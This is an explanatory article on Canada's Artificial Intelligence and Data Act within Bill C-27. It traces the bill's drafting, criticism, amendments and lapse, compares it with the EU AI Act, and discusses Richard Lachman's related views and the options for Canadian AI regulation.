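# Richard Lachman on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and Bill C-27

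## Richard Lachman and the history of Bill C-27

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a federal bill that would have rewritten Canada's privacy law for businesses and created the country's first statute on artificial intelligence, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The government tabled the bill in June 2022, and it lapsed in January 2025. In between, lawyers, academics and companies argued over it at length, often about how much of AIDA the government meant to fill in later.

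Richard Lachman is a professor of digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University who comments in the media on the ethics of technology. He has made no known statement about AIDA or Bill C-27, and it is unclear whether he testified or sent a brief to the House of Commons committee that studied the bill. He has published arguments about who should be responsible for software that makes decisions about people. AIDA addressed the same subject, but any link between his arguments and the bill is an inference.

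### Lachman's work and ideas

Lachman earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a master's at the MIT Media Lab, in a group that worked on interactive cinema. His doctorate is from the University of New England in Australia. According to his staff profile at Toronto Metropolitan University, he directs Zone Learning, a network of ten incubators across the campus, and is also a producer who has won a Gemini Award (a Canadian television prize) and worked on computer games that shipped millions of copies.

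His research is mostly about what people can do with new media. A second profile from Toronto Metropolitan University lists the ethics of AI and technology among his interests, along with games, virtual reality and digital documentary. The publications it lists, none of which are legal scholarship, include a study of virtual tourism for older people in residential care, a virtual-reality rhythm game for teaching emotional regulation, and a 2020 book chapter on AI in media and entertainment, co-written with Joffe.

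Lachman set out his views on responsibility most fully in a January 2018 essay, more than four years before the bill. According to Social Science Space's *Scientists in Need of Arts Training* (2018), the essay first ran in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The World Economic Forum republished it a month later as *Why scientists need arts training for the safety of society* (2018). Lachman starts from C.P. Snow's 1959 lecture on the rift between scientists and literary people, and asks how universities should prepare students whose software may reach millions. He complains that too many of them will spend whole careers on advertising or high-frequency trading without working on the larger questions of their time.

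He says the first of those questions concerns software that affects criminal sentencing and hiring. He calls such systems unmonitored "black boxes" and warns that racial bias, special interests or bad science may be influencing them. Outsiders can't check, he says, because intellectual property law shields some of these systems from scrutiny, and others are too complex. The complex ones are built with deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and even their developers may be unable to decode them.

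Secrecy and unintelligibility are different problems for a legislator, though Lachman doesn't dwell on the difference. A statute can deal with secrecy fairly directly, by making a company open its records to a regulator or publish a description of what its system does. But no disclosure rule will make a network intelligible to the people who built it, so the law has to address that problem another way, such as by requiring tests of how the system treats different groups of applicants. Years later, the Canadian government included hiring and the courts among the uses it proposed to treat as "high-impact", AIDA's term for the systems to which its main duties would apply. This is probably weak evidence of Lachman's influence, since both were common examples by then, but it shows that he and the bill's drafters were worried about some of the same systems.

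In 2018, he proposed education as the remedy. He wanted ethics taught throughout science and engineering degrees, including the question of whether to develop certain technologies at all. He asked scientists to treat policy and social impact as part of their job, rather than asking policy-makers to be scientists, and he wanted developers to work directly with the people their products affect. He cited medicine as a precedent, where scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers withheld syphilis treatment from Black men for decades, helped launch the field of bioethics.

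It's a good precedent, but it somewhat weakens the essay's emphasis on the curriculum, because it supports some legislation as well as humanities courses. After the Tuskegee study became public, the US Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974. Ethics boards review so much American medical research today because federal rules require it, and better teaching alone would hardly have led to that.

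*Digital Wisdom: Searching for Agency in the Age of AI* (Lachman, 2026), the book that followed, is written for the general public and has a chapter on governments. Its publisher, Routledge, puts "an active role in reshaping technology" at its core. Companies, governments and ordinary people should all take part in that reshaping. Routledge's description treats ordinary people as more than users, because many of them work for those companies and governments and can push for change from inside.

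According to the same description, organizations now combine, share and act on personal data in ways that seem "fundamentally different than our laws or principles once assumed". Consent illustrates the point, though the example is not Lachman's. A privacy law based on consent assumes that people who hand over information can tell roughly how it will be used. A shopper may agree to let a store keep a list of purchases. If the store merges that list with location data and infers a pregnancy or an illness, the shopper never agreed to that, even though each separate disclosure was lawful.

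It is harder to judge how much Lachman expects from legislation. The first eight chapters of his book cover topics such as privacy, reputation, news and trust in algorithms. In the second part, the chapter on governments and institutions comes between one on education and one on industry, so government appears to be only one of several means of change. Routledge also calls digital wisdom "a mindset rather than a simple set of steps to follow", a description that does not fit a legislative program. The book came out on 27 February 2026, more than a year after Bill C-27 had lapsed.

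In October 2025, Lachman discussed AI and teenagers on television, with regulation as the explicit topic. The headline of BNN Bloomberg's *Age verification is not effortless* (2025) summarizes his point that checking ages takes effort and changes people's relationship to the internet. A site that must keep out children has to ask everyone for proof of age, including adults. The headline suggests that he considers a safeguard's drawbacks as well as its purpose, though it isn't enough to show that he opposes regulation.

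Lachman is a technologist and teacher with a long-standing interest in ethics. His work is much more relevant to why a country might want an AI law than to whether a given definition in a bill like C-27 would hold up in court. The criticism in Toronto Metropolitan University's (2023) news feature on AI and its regulation came from his colleague Daniel Tsai, a lecturer there, not from Lachman.

### Three acts in one bill

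The bill would have enacted three statutes. According to BLG's *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2022), a law firm's briefing for businesses, most of the bill was a reworked version of Bill C-11, a 2020 privacy bill. Bill C-11 had lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the 2021 election. The new bill was the government's second attempt at privacy reform, this time with rules for AI added.

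The main part of Bill C-27, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, would have replaced the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which dates from 2000 and governs how businesses handle personal information. Under PIPEDA, the federal privacy commissioner can investigate a company and recommend changes but cannot order them. The new act would have let the commissioner issue orders, and it allowed for penalties of up to 3 percent of a company's global revenue or $10 million, whichever was higher, with larger fines for the most serious offences. It would also have covered businesses' use of AI, requiring them to explain, on request, any automated decision that had a significant impact on someone.

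The second statute, the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act, would have set up a new tribunal to hear appeals from the commissioner's decisions. The tribunal would also have decided whether to impose penalties recommended by the commissioner.

AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27 and the only one with no predecessor in Bill C-11. It would have placed duties on businesses that build and run high-impact AI systems. Most of these duties were to be set out later in regulations, the detailed binding rules that a government makes under an act after Parliament has passed it. Because AIDA shared a bill with the privacy reforms, it could move only as fast as they did. Members of Parliament who liked one part and distrusted another had to consider them together, and a dispute about the proposed privacy tribunal could delay the AI rules.

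### From tabling to prorogation

François-Philippe Champagne, then minister of innovation, science and industry, tabled Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. *The Dawn of AI Law*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, gives that date, while BLG, another law firm, gives 15 June. Tabling, which Parliament calls first reading, only places a bill before the House. At second reading, members hold their first debate on the principle of the bill and vote on whether to take it further.

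Bill C-27 passed second reading on 24 April 2023, ten months after it was tabled. The date comes from a photo caption in The Hill Times, an Ottawa newspaper, beside an article by Gazendam, a policy researcher at the University of Toronto. A committee still had to examine the bill and report back, the House had to consider that report and hold a third and final vote, and the Senate had to put the bill through its own readings before it could receive royal assent and become law.

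Bill C-27 went to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Champagne appeared before the committee on 26 September 2023 and said the government was considering amendments to both the privacy act and AIDA after feedback from outside groups and opposition parties. Two days later, the committee adopted a motion calling for the draft amendments. Officials from his department appeared on 17 October, and on 28 November the minister sent the chair a letter about the amendments (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). The government now proposed large changes to AIDA, including naming the kinds of system that would count as high-impact, which the original text had left open.

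Witnesses who testified that autumn were commenting on a bill that its sponsor had promised to change, and for the first two months they did not have the full wording of the changes. The committee continued hearing witnesses and in 2024 began clause-by-clause study, in which members vote on each provision and any amendments to it. They had not finished by the end of the year, so the bill never went back to the House.

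On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once his party had chosen a new leader, and that the governor general had agreed to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation formally ends a parliamentary session. Members keep their seats, but committees stop work and every government bill that has not received royal assent lapses. Bill C-27, which included AIDA, therefore "died on the order paper", the House's official agenda.

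After prorogation, the House can agree to bring a government bill back at the stage it had reached when a new session opens in the same Parliament, and it has done so many times. If members had returned on 24 March, when the new session was due to begin, the government could have asked them to restore C-27 to the industry committee with its second-reading vote intact. But Mark Carney, who had succeeded Trudeau as prime minister, called an election on 23 March, which dissolved Parliament. After dissolution, a government that wants the same law has to table a new bill and start again from first reading.

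The Liberals, who had written C-27, won that election and could have done just that. The election calendar had ended the old bill, but the government chose not to introduce a new one because it had other priorities by then. Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* reports that Solomon argued the country should move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The government also proposed to spend more than $1 billion over five years on AI and quantum computing.

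In February 2026, McGill University's *Experts* (2026) noted that Canada still had no binding federal regulation of AI. It was commenting on a case in which OpenAI had suspended a ChatGPT account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge shooter six months before the killings and had not alerted Canadian authorities. In March, Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026) described Canada as relying on general rules and sector-specific laws while it waited for a national AI strategy.

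## What AIDA would have required and why it was called vague

### The bill as tabled

AIDA was a short statute of 41 sections, most of them about private companies. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* describes it as limited to AI in international and interprovincial trade. An employer that built a tool and used it inside one province could therefore have argued that the act did not apply. The act exempted federal government institutions and anything under the direction or control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, which handles signals intelligence. Cabinet could also make regulations exempting products and services controlled by other federal or provincial agencies.

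Within those limits, the act was broad. The law firm AHBL quotes the act's definition of an AI system, which covered technology that processes data about human activities "autonomously or partly autonomously" through machine learning, a neural network, a genetic algorithm "or another technique". A company was responsible for such a system if it designed, developed or made it available, or managed its operation, so a software maker and its customer could both be responsible for the same product.

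AIDA would have required those responsible for an AI system to first assess whether it was high-impact. The bill defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria in regulations, but those regulations did not exist. A company therefore could not tell from AIDA's 41 sections whether the main duties would apply to it.

AIDA would have required a company responsible for a high-impact system to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or "biased output", then monitor whether people followed those measures and whether they worked. The company had to keep general records of the measures and of its reasons for classifying the system as it had. Anyone who sold or ran the system had to publish a plain-language description of its use, its output and the mitigation measures. If use of the system caused material harm, or was likely to, the company had to notify the minister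 as soon as feasible. Companies working with anonymized data also needed measures for how they anonymized and managed it, whatever the system's impact.

The bill defined some of its key terms. Harm meant bodily or mental injury, property damage or financial loss suffered by an individual. Biased output meant output that treats someone adversely, directly or indirectly and "without justification", on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. But cabinet could decide by regulation what counted as a justification, and many discrimination cases depend on that question. Regulations would also have settled what "material harm" was, how a company should assess its system, what its mitigation measures had to include, what records it had to keep and who was qualified to audit it. The bill did not define "serious harm" or specifically provide for a later definition.

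A minister, by default the minister of industry, would have enforced the act. The minister could order a company to hand over records and, with reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the rules, to pay for an audit. After the audit, the minister could order changes. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it. The bill also allowed, but did not require, the minister to appoint a senior official in the department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, with whatever powers the minister chose to delegate.

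Breaching these duties would have been an offence. A court could have fined a company convicted on indictment, the procedure for serious crimes, up to $10 million or 3 percent of its gross global revenue for the previous year, whichever was greater. On summary conviction, a simpler procedure, the maximum would have been $5 million or 2 percent. A company would have had a defence if it showed that it had exercised due diligence.

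AIDA's second part would have created more serious offences. One was building or using AI with personal information that a person knew or believed came from a crime. Another was releasing a system that caused serious harm when the person knew such harm was likely or was reckless about it. The third was releasing a system to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. The maximum fine for these offences was higher, at $25 million or 5 percent of revenue, and an individual could have gone to prison for up to five years less a day. The bill also allowed for administrative penalties, which need no criminal trial, but left the amounts, the list of violations and the appeals to regulations.

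### Certainty for companies, rights for everyone else

Company lawyers complained that they could not advise clients because they did not know which systems AIDA would cover. "What is a high-impact AI system? We don't know yet," Charles Morgan of McCarthy Tétrault said in Canadian Lawyer's *Massive interest in AI comes with significant responsibilities*. A firm deciding whether to build a credit-scoring product could not tell whether it would have to comply or estimate what compliance would cost. Michael Fekete of Osler said in Research Money's *Federal legislation to protect Canadians against AI harms could stifle innovation* that there were certainly no consultations before the government introduced AIDA.

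Barry Sookman, also of McCarthy Tétrault, raised a more constitutional objection. He told the industry committee that the bill gave a cabinet minister so much power as to be "an affront to Parliament", according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law 'fundamentally flawed,' Parliament told* (2023). If the substance of the law is left to regulations, members vote for the act without having seen the rules they are approving.

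In November 2022 the government agreed that the House would vote on AIDA separately from the bill's two privacy acts. IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals, attributed this largely to AIDA's vagueness and its reliance on regulation. AIDA stayed in the bill and went to committee with the rest of it.

Scholars and rights groups also disliked the gaps, for nearly the opposite reason. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought the government should start over. Geist (2023) wrote that the bill was "severely lacking in detail" and left almost all the work to a regulation-making process that would take years. Cabinet can weaken a regulation without the vote of Parliament needed to remove a protection from a statute, so groups that wanted durable rights had good reason to distrust a promise to add them later by regulation.

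Some of their complaints were about what the bill did define. The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* quotes Christelle Tessono, then a fellow at Princeton, saying that the bill "doesn't address the human rights implications of algorithmic systems". The bill defined harm as harm to an individual, so she and others feared it would miss collective harm. Suppose a résumé filter takes a few points off every applicant from one neighbourhood. The pattern may be obvious across 10,000 applications, even though no single applicant can show that she would otherwise have got the job. The bias rule might apply if the neighbourhood was a proxy for race, but not if it was a proxy for poverty, which is not a prohibited ground of discrimination under the Canadian Human Rights Act.

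ICLMG (2023), a civil liberties coalition, asked the committee to add group-based harms to the definition and widen the act's scope. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association sent 23 recommendations, and Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* lists stronger rights protections among the association's priorities. Lachman's colleague Daniel Tsai also said the proposal's mandate was too narrow, according to Toronto Metropolitan University.

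More detail alone would not have satisfied both the companies and the rights groups, because a precise but short list of regulated systems would have pleased many companies while giving the rights groups very little.

Lachman's 2018 complaint about hiring software is closer to the rights groups' position than to the companies'. But his complaint was about what outsiders could inspect, and he did not discuss how a statute should divide the work between Parliament and cabinet.

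### The case for an open text

The government left so much out because it saw AIDA's framework as "the first step towards a new regulatory system", according to its companion document to the bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. In National Magazine's *Canada sits on the fence in regulating AI*, Chris Ferguson, a technology lawyer at Fasken, described the approach as "more open-ended for now", in contrast with the EU's. Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, treats the bill as a case of "agile" regulation, in which rules for a fast-moving technology should be easy to revise, but she is critical of the result.

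Dawson, a former senior adviser on AI policy in the department behind the bill, argued in The Logic's *Businesses warn Ottawa's proposal for AI rules are too vague* that the alternatives to the bill's open wording would be worse. The best evidence for the open wording came from Europe, where the EU had proposed a more prescriptive act in April 2021, with a list of high-risk systems and set duties for their makers and users. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, European legislators had to adapt their text to generative AI.

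Dawson's point about long statutes is fair, but it is a weak defence of AIDA as tabled. The Canadian definition of an AI system was probably wide enough to cover ChatGPT, yet the bill left OpenAI as unsure of its duties as everyone else. A law can also be both specific and adaptable. Parliament can put a list in a schedule and let cabinet amend it, as Canada already does for hazardous products. Dawson's argument supports letting cabinet revise the rules, but it doesn't explain why the bill had no initial list.

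### The November 2023 amendments

The government more or less conceded this. Champagne's letter to the committee, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, acknowledged that the most consistent request had been for more clarity. The amendments replaced the missing criteria with a schedule of seven classes of use:

- employment decisions, including recruitment, pay and promotion
- decisions on whether to provide services to a person, at what cost and in what order
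- biometric identification, and the assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
- police work

A system was high-impact if any of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a class. Cabinet could add, change or delete classes, but had to weigh how severe the effects could be, human rights, the circumstances of the people affected and whether another law already covered the use.

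In the tabled bill, developers and operators had much the same obligations, and developers had objected to being held responsible for what happened after a sale. The amendments also divided the duties by role, with separate lists for the supplier of a machine learning model, the company selling a finished system and the organization running it. Any system that a person might mistake for a human had to identify itself promptly as AI, whether or not it was high-impact.

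The amendments gave makers of general-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, their own duties. Before release, a maker would have had to assess foreseeable adverse impacts, mitigate the risks, test the mitigation and make "best efforts" to let the public recognize the system's output as AI-generated. A qualified third party would then have had to assess the maker's compliance. The amendments did not require this for high-impact systems, so in this respect the burden on makers of general-purpose systems was heavier. A general-purpose system became high-impact only if an intended use fell within a listed class, so Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* is not quite right to complain that AIDA deemed general-purpose AI automatically high-risk.

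The commissioner gained powers that included entering business premises, copying data and testing systems during an audit. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds. This partly met the objection that a department charged with promoting the AI industry would also police it. But the commissioner would still have worked inside that department, and the minister kept the power to order remedies. If the minister did not designate a commissioner, the minister would exercise the commissioner's powers too.

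Much of the detail was still missing. Six of the eight requirements in the main clause on selling a high-impact system referred directly to regulations, and a seventh did so indirectly, through the rules for machine learning models. Only the duty to test mitigation measures did not depend on regulations. The clause also required the seller to have taken "all measures prescribed by regulation", which let cabinet add almost any requirement.

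*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Deeth Williams Wall, Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), a law firm's merged text, shows what the amendments left unchanged. "Serious harm" still had no definition, although it now triggered a duty to shut a system down. Harm still meant harm to individuals. Cabinet had to consider effects on society when it changed the list of classes, but a company's duty to mitigate still covered only harm and biased output, so the rights groups got perhaps half of what they wanted. The offence of obstructing an investigation still applied to people carrying out a "regulated activity", although the amendments deleted the definition of that term.

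Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, also called the list itself vague and broader than the EU's equivalent. For example, the class on services, read literally, covers a bank deciding on a mortgage, but also a ride-hailing app deciding whom to pick up first. The government answered that obligations would scale with risk, so a trivial use would need minimal effort, but how they scaled would again depend partly on regulations. In a commentary for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank, Sookman added that officials could make the rules, issue shutdown orders and levy fines with no right of appeal. Companies could presumably still have sought judicial review, in which a court decides whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, but that is a narrower remedy than an appeal.

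### A hiring tool under the three texts

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) regulates AI by category of risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, which are either parts of products already under safety law or systems used for purposes the act lists. It also sets transparency requirements for some others, including chatbots. Most remaining systems face few requirements, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

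In a hypothetical case, a software company with $1 billion in global revenue sells a tool for ranking job applicants. A retailer uses it in several provinces to cut 2,000 résumés to a shortlist of 50. The tool was trained on past hiring decisions and marks down applicants with gaps in employment, which puts women who have taken maternity leave at a disadvantage.

Under AIDA as tabled, both companies would have had to assess whether the tool was high-impact. A careful lawyer would have guessed that it was, because the companion document listed screening systems that affect access to employment among those of interest to the government, but that document was not law. If the tool was high-impact, both companies would have had to mitigate biased output, and the tool's penalty for employment gaps could have qualified as indirect discrimination by sex. The retailer's ability to justify that penalty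 as a sign of recent experience might have depended on a regulation that did not yet exist.

The amendments removed the first doubt, because recruitment and hiring were in the first class on the schedule. They also required the software company to assess and test the tool before sale and supply a manual, and the retailer to keep people overseeing it and give users a way to report on its performance.

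In the EU, recruitment tools are on the high-risk list. A provider can claim an exception for a listed system it considers not high-risk, but it must document that view and register, according to the text of the act reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. This tool could not use the exception because it profiles people.

| | AIDA as tabled | AIDA as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the main duties apply? | Unknown until regulations set the criteria | Yes | Yes |
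| Software company | Mitigate and monitor risks, keep records, publish a description | Assess impacts, mitigate, test, build in human oversight, ensure reliability, write a manual | Manage risks, check data quality, document and log, build in human oversight, ensure accuracy, assess conformity, register |
| Retailer | Largely the same as the software company | Oversee, test, take feedback, publish a description, stop and report after serious harm | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, keep logs, report serious incidents |
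| Must applicants learn of the tool? | No direct notice | Only if they might mistake it for a person | Yes |
| Maximum fine for breaching these duties | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |

For an applicant, notice may be the biggest difference. Under either version of AIDA, she could have found a description of the tool on a website, if she knew to look. Under the EU act, the retailer has to tell her it is using the tool, and she can ask for an explanation if a decision based on it significantly affects her. But the act does not require an ordinary private employer to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The legal note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* explains that this duty applies to public authorities and to companies judging creditworthiness or pricing insurance.

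The EU act also defines duties in more detail. It requires, for instance, that training data be relevant and sufficiently representative, where the amended AIDA would have required measures on data "in accordance with the regulations". The EU put the basic requirements into the law but also left detail for later. According to the same note, standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that companies can follow to gain a presumption of compliance.

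If the tool also read applicants' emotions from video interviews, the amended AIDA would have classed it as high-impact and allowed it, subject to the usual duties. The EU, by contrast, bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission interprets the ban as covering recruitment.

The fines are the same because both laws set them at 3 percent. On $1 billion, that is $30 million, which exceeds both AIDA's fixed amount of $10 million and, at recent exchange rates, the EU's €15 million. If the software company had knowingly trained the tool on stolen résumés, AIDA's maximum would have been 5 percent, or $50 million. The EU's maximum for a banned practice, such as the emotion-reading version, is 7 percent, or $70 million.

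But a Canadian court could have imposed the $30 million fine only after a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas the EU's fines are administrative. Prosecutors would probably have kept criminal charges for the worst cases. An ordinary breach would more likely have led to an administrative penalty, and neither version of AIDA set a maximum for those penalties.

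## The pace of regulation and what Canada should do instead

### Too slow or too rushed

A common complaint is that Canadian AI policy came too slowly. Turner wrote in *A race to regulate* that Canada was falling behind the EU and that the federal ministry would not say when it might propose a new bill. According to Toronto Metropolitan University, Lachman's colleague Tsai had warned in 2023 that AI was outpacing the policies that could guard against its misuse. Lachman has made no known comment on AIDA's speed, but the dates are enough to test the complaint.

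Bill C-27 spent nearly 31 months in Parliament and never left committee. The EU's AI Act took about 39 months, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. The EU didn't have a law after 31 months either, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments had each adopted a complete version of the text, and negotiators reached a political agreement the next month, in December 2023. Canadian MPs never got past a vote on their bill's principle.

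Canada also started 14 months later than the European Union. If AIDA had moved at the European pace from June 2022, it would have become law in September 2025, a month before the scheduled federal election. Companies would still have had time to prepare, because the government's companion document allowed at least two more years for writing regulations, which would have put the start of the main duties in about September 2027. The late start delayed the bill by a little over a year, whereas its slow passage left it exposed to an early election.

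Much of that delay came before the committee had looked closely at the text. Ten months passed between tabling and the second-reading vote, and another five before the minister answered the committee's questions. The committee then had the two privacy acts to consider before AIDA, because committees normally take a bill's clauses in order and AIDA came last.

An earlier start might not have produced a better law. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the government tabled AIDA, so a bill from 2021 would have needed late changes to cover general-purpose systems, as the EU's did. Teresa Scassa, the law professor who had criticized AIDA's "agile" design, told The Logic that there was no prize for being earliest and that she wanted a national conversation first.

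Others thought the government had rushed. Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) began their recommendations on AIDA by calling for adequate public consultation. Geist told the industry committee that to "race ahead with no consultation" was the wrong way to make rules that all Canadians had an interest in, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He made the same objection to the government's guardrails for generative AI, which officials had discussed privately over a summer before releasing them.

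Sam Andrey of the Dais, a think tank at Lachman's university, made both complaints. He was one of Tessono's co-authors, and he also told MPs that Canada was moving quickly by world standards but needed "to move more quickly". In the same testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he said Canada had a "second-mover advantage", meaning it could learn from other countries' flawed laws.

His two positions are compatible, since the government drafted AIDA without much outside advice and Parliament was then slow to consider it. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, connect the two more closely, arguing that a series of missed opportunities "so delayed the Act that it died". They are partly right, because the government spent the autumn of 2023 rewriting a text that consultation could have improved before it was tabled. Six months of hearings in early 2022 would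 have been a small delay by comparison. But the privacy acts also caused delays, and Trudeau's resignation had little to do with AI.

### What Europe's postponement changes

Europe is a less convenient example than it was when AIDA lapsed. The EU's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. AI systems there must now tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes and similar content must be labelled, according to Global News' *Europe’s new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?* (2026). But the EU has postponed its high-risk duties, most of which were due to start on the same day. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment moved them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under safety law.

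A European employer can therefore use a tool that ranks job applicants for another year before the EU act requires human oversight or notice to applicants, although EU privacy law still applies. If AIDA had moved at the European pace, its duties for the same tool would have started about three months before Europe's.

The postponement weakens the argument that Canada should copy Europe because its model works, since no company has yet had to operate under the high-risk rules. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Critics of AIDA had objected to a law whose regulations did not exist, and the EU had a similar problem with a far longer statute. The EU's problem is milder because European companies can at least read which duties are coming, and its bans and rules for general-purpose models already apply.

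The commercial case for following Europe mostly still holds. A Canadian company that sells a high-risk system in the EU will have to meet European rules, and similar rules at home would let it do much of the compliance work once. Canada could also start with the European rules that are in force, such as those on notices and labels, but it would have to choose how far to go. The Canadian Bar Association's *Advancing AI transparency* recommends a proportionate approach based on risk instead of a label on every use of AI. If every email edited with a grammar checker carries a label, readers will soon ignore labels, including those on deepfakes.

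### Lachman on education and age checks

Lachman has not publicly proposed a replacement for AIDA. His clearest recommendation is in a 2018 essay, republished by the World Economic Forum, in which he called for ethics teaching so that scientists and engineers do not become mere "cogs in the engine of economic development". Routledge describes his 2026 book as offering suggestions, though "not exhaustive" ones, for how schools, industries and governments could change.

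Brandusescu and Sieber make a related complaint that much of AIDA itself is "explicitly tied to economic development". This emphasis is unsurprising, since the ministry that wrote the bill has the job of helping industry grow.

The Tumbler Ridge case gives some support to Lachman's faith in education. Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, called OpenAI's failure to alert the police "an egregious human error", according to The Star's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* (2026). If he is right, people misjudged the information they had, and better training in ethics might help prevent such errors. But a company can still overrule an employee with good judgment, and today's students will take years to reach jobs where they make such decisions. A legal duty would apply to every company from the day it took effect.

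Lachman came closest to the current legislation in his October 2025 interview with BNN Bloomberg, with his remark about the drawbacks of age verification.

Eight months later, on 10 June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill that covers AI chatbots and includes a social media ban for young people. To enforce an age limit, a site can ask for identity documents or estimate a user's age from a photograph. Asking for documents creates a record that links a legal name to an account. Estimates from photographs are least reliable for people near the age limit, so a site may admit a 15-year-old and block a 17-year-old.

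The journalist Maria Cheng reported that companies could get an exemption from the ban if they meet criteria set by a new regulator. Meta, which has a commercial interest in the matter, called such bans "counterproductive". A Canadian ban could also face a court challenge under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In a November 2026 podcast episode, Geist discussed why France's Constitutional Council had struck down that country's ban on social media for under-15s, though French law doesn't indicate how a Canadian court would rule.

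Lachman's remark applies as much to how a rule is designed as to whether there should be one. A law that requires a chatbot to handle talk of suicide safely for every user doesn't need the age check that a law keeping children away from the chatbot would.

### The alternatives to AIDA

Parliament could try again with a general law, which could cover harms that nobody has listed yet and less visible ones, such as those caused by a biased hiring tool, that rarely cause a public outcry. It might also give businesses one place to look up their duties. In *Study on the opportunities and challenges of artificial intelligence*, a submission to a Senate committee, Laidlaw (2026) puts regulatory certainty for innovators and investors first among her principles for Canadian AI law. She also wants rigorous accountability without needless complexity, which AIDA's drafters failed to achieve. Mondaq's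 article on AIDA's demise proposes extending a new act to the public sector because governments, unlike businesses such as grocery stores, have armed force.

The same Mondaq article identifies the division of powers as the main legal obstacle. Ottawa can regulate trade between provinces, but the provinces control most employment, health care and policing. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada found that much of the federal Impact Assessment Act exceeded Parliament's powers, which the article treats as a warning. As an example of someone outside federal jurisdiction, it gives a computer science professor doing basic AI research at a university. This limit is hard to reconcile with the advice to cover the whole public sector, because a federal act regulating how provincial police forces and hospitals use AI would invite a similar challenge. A new act could cover federal departments, which AIDA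 exempted, and leave provincial bodies to the provinces.

Separate laws for particular harms would not need to define "high-impact". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urged ministers to act immediately on consumer chatbots and cited two cases. In Tumbler Ridge, eight people died after OpenAI's systems had repeatedly flagged the shooter's conversations. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to generate millions of sexualized images of women and children without their consent. Legislators can write a legal duty around cases like these, and voters can see why it matters. Helen Hayes, in a policy brief for Mila, a Montreal AI institute, argues that neither Bill C-27 nor the earlier online harms bill, C-63, properly addressed the risks chatbots pose to young users. She reports that 69 percent of survey respondents supported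 stricter federal regulation of AI.

In The Logic's *Regulating chatbots increasing privacy concerns* (2026), advocates warn that efforts to prevent another tragedy could expose Canadians' intimate exchanges with chatbots. If a law required companies to report dangerous users to the police, ten million Canadians used chatbots, and filters wrongly flagged one user in 10,000 each year, the police would receive 1,000 false reports a year. A higher threshold for reporting would reduce that number but miss more dangerous users. Laws of this kind also tend to follow the news, so harms that cause no scandal may go unregulated for a long time.

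Canada could instead rely on the laws it has. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that after AIDA failed, federal regulators turned to a mix that includes privacy, human rights, consumer protection and competition law. These laws already have regulators and case law, and most apply whatever technology a company uses. For example, a woman who loses a job because software marked down her maternity leave can already bring a human rights complaint for sex discrimination. Osler also argues that AI is difficult to regulate as one thing because it has so many purposes.

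She has to know about the software first. Ontario has dealt with part of this problem. Since January 2026, it has required employers with 25 or more staff to disclose in public job postings whether they use AI to screen applicants. But she won't learn from the notice how the tool treats gaps in employment. This is the "black box" that worried Lachman in 2018, and a law that depends on individual complaints does little about it.

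Voluntary codes can fill some of the gaps quickly. The government issued one for generative AI in September 2023, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute has discussed a federal guide that builds on it. A code lets officials test wording before Parliament makes it binding, and it gives useful instructions to companies that want to behave well. But a company can decline to sign, or sign and then ignore the code without paying a fine. The decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter was also made under company policy, which counts against leaving such choices to companies.

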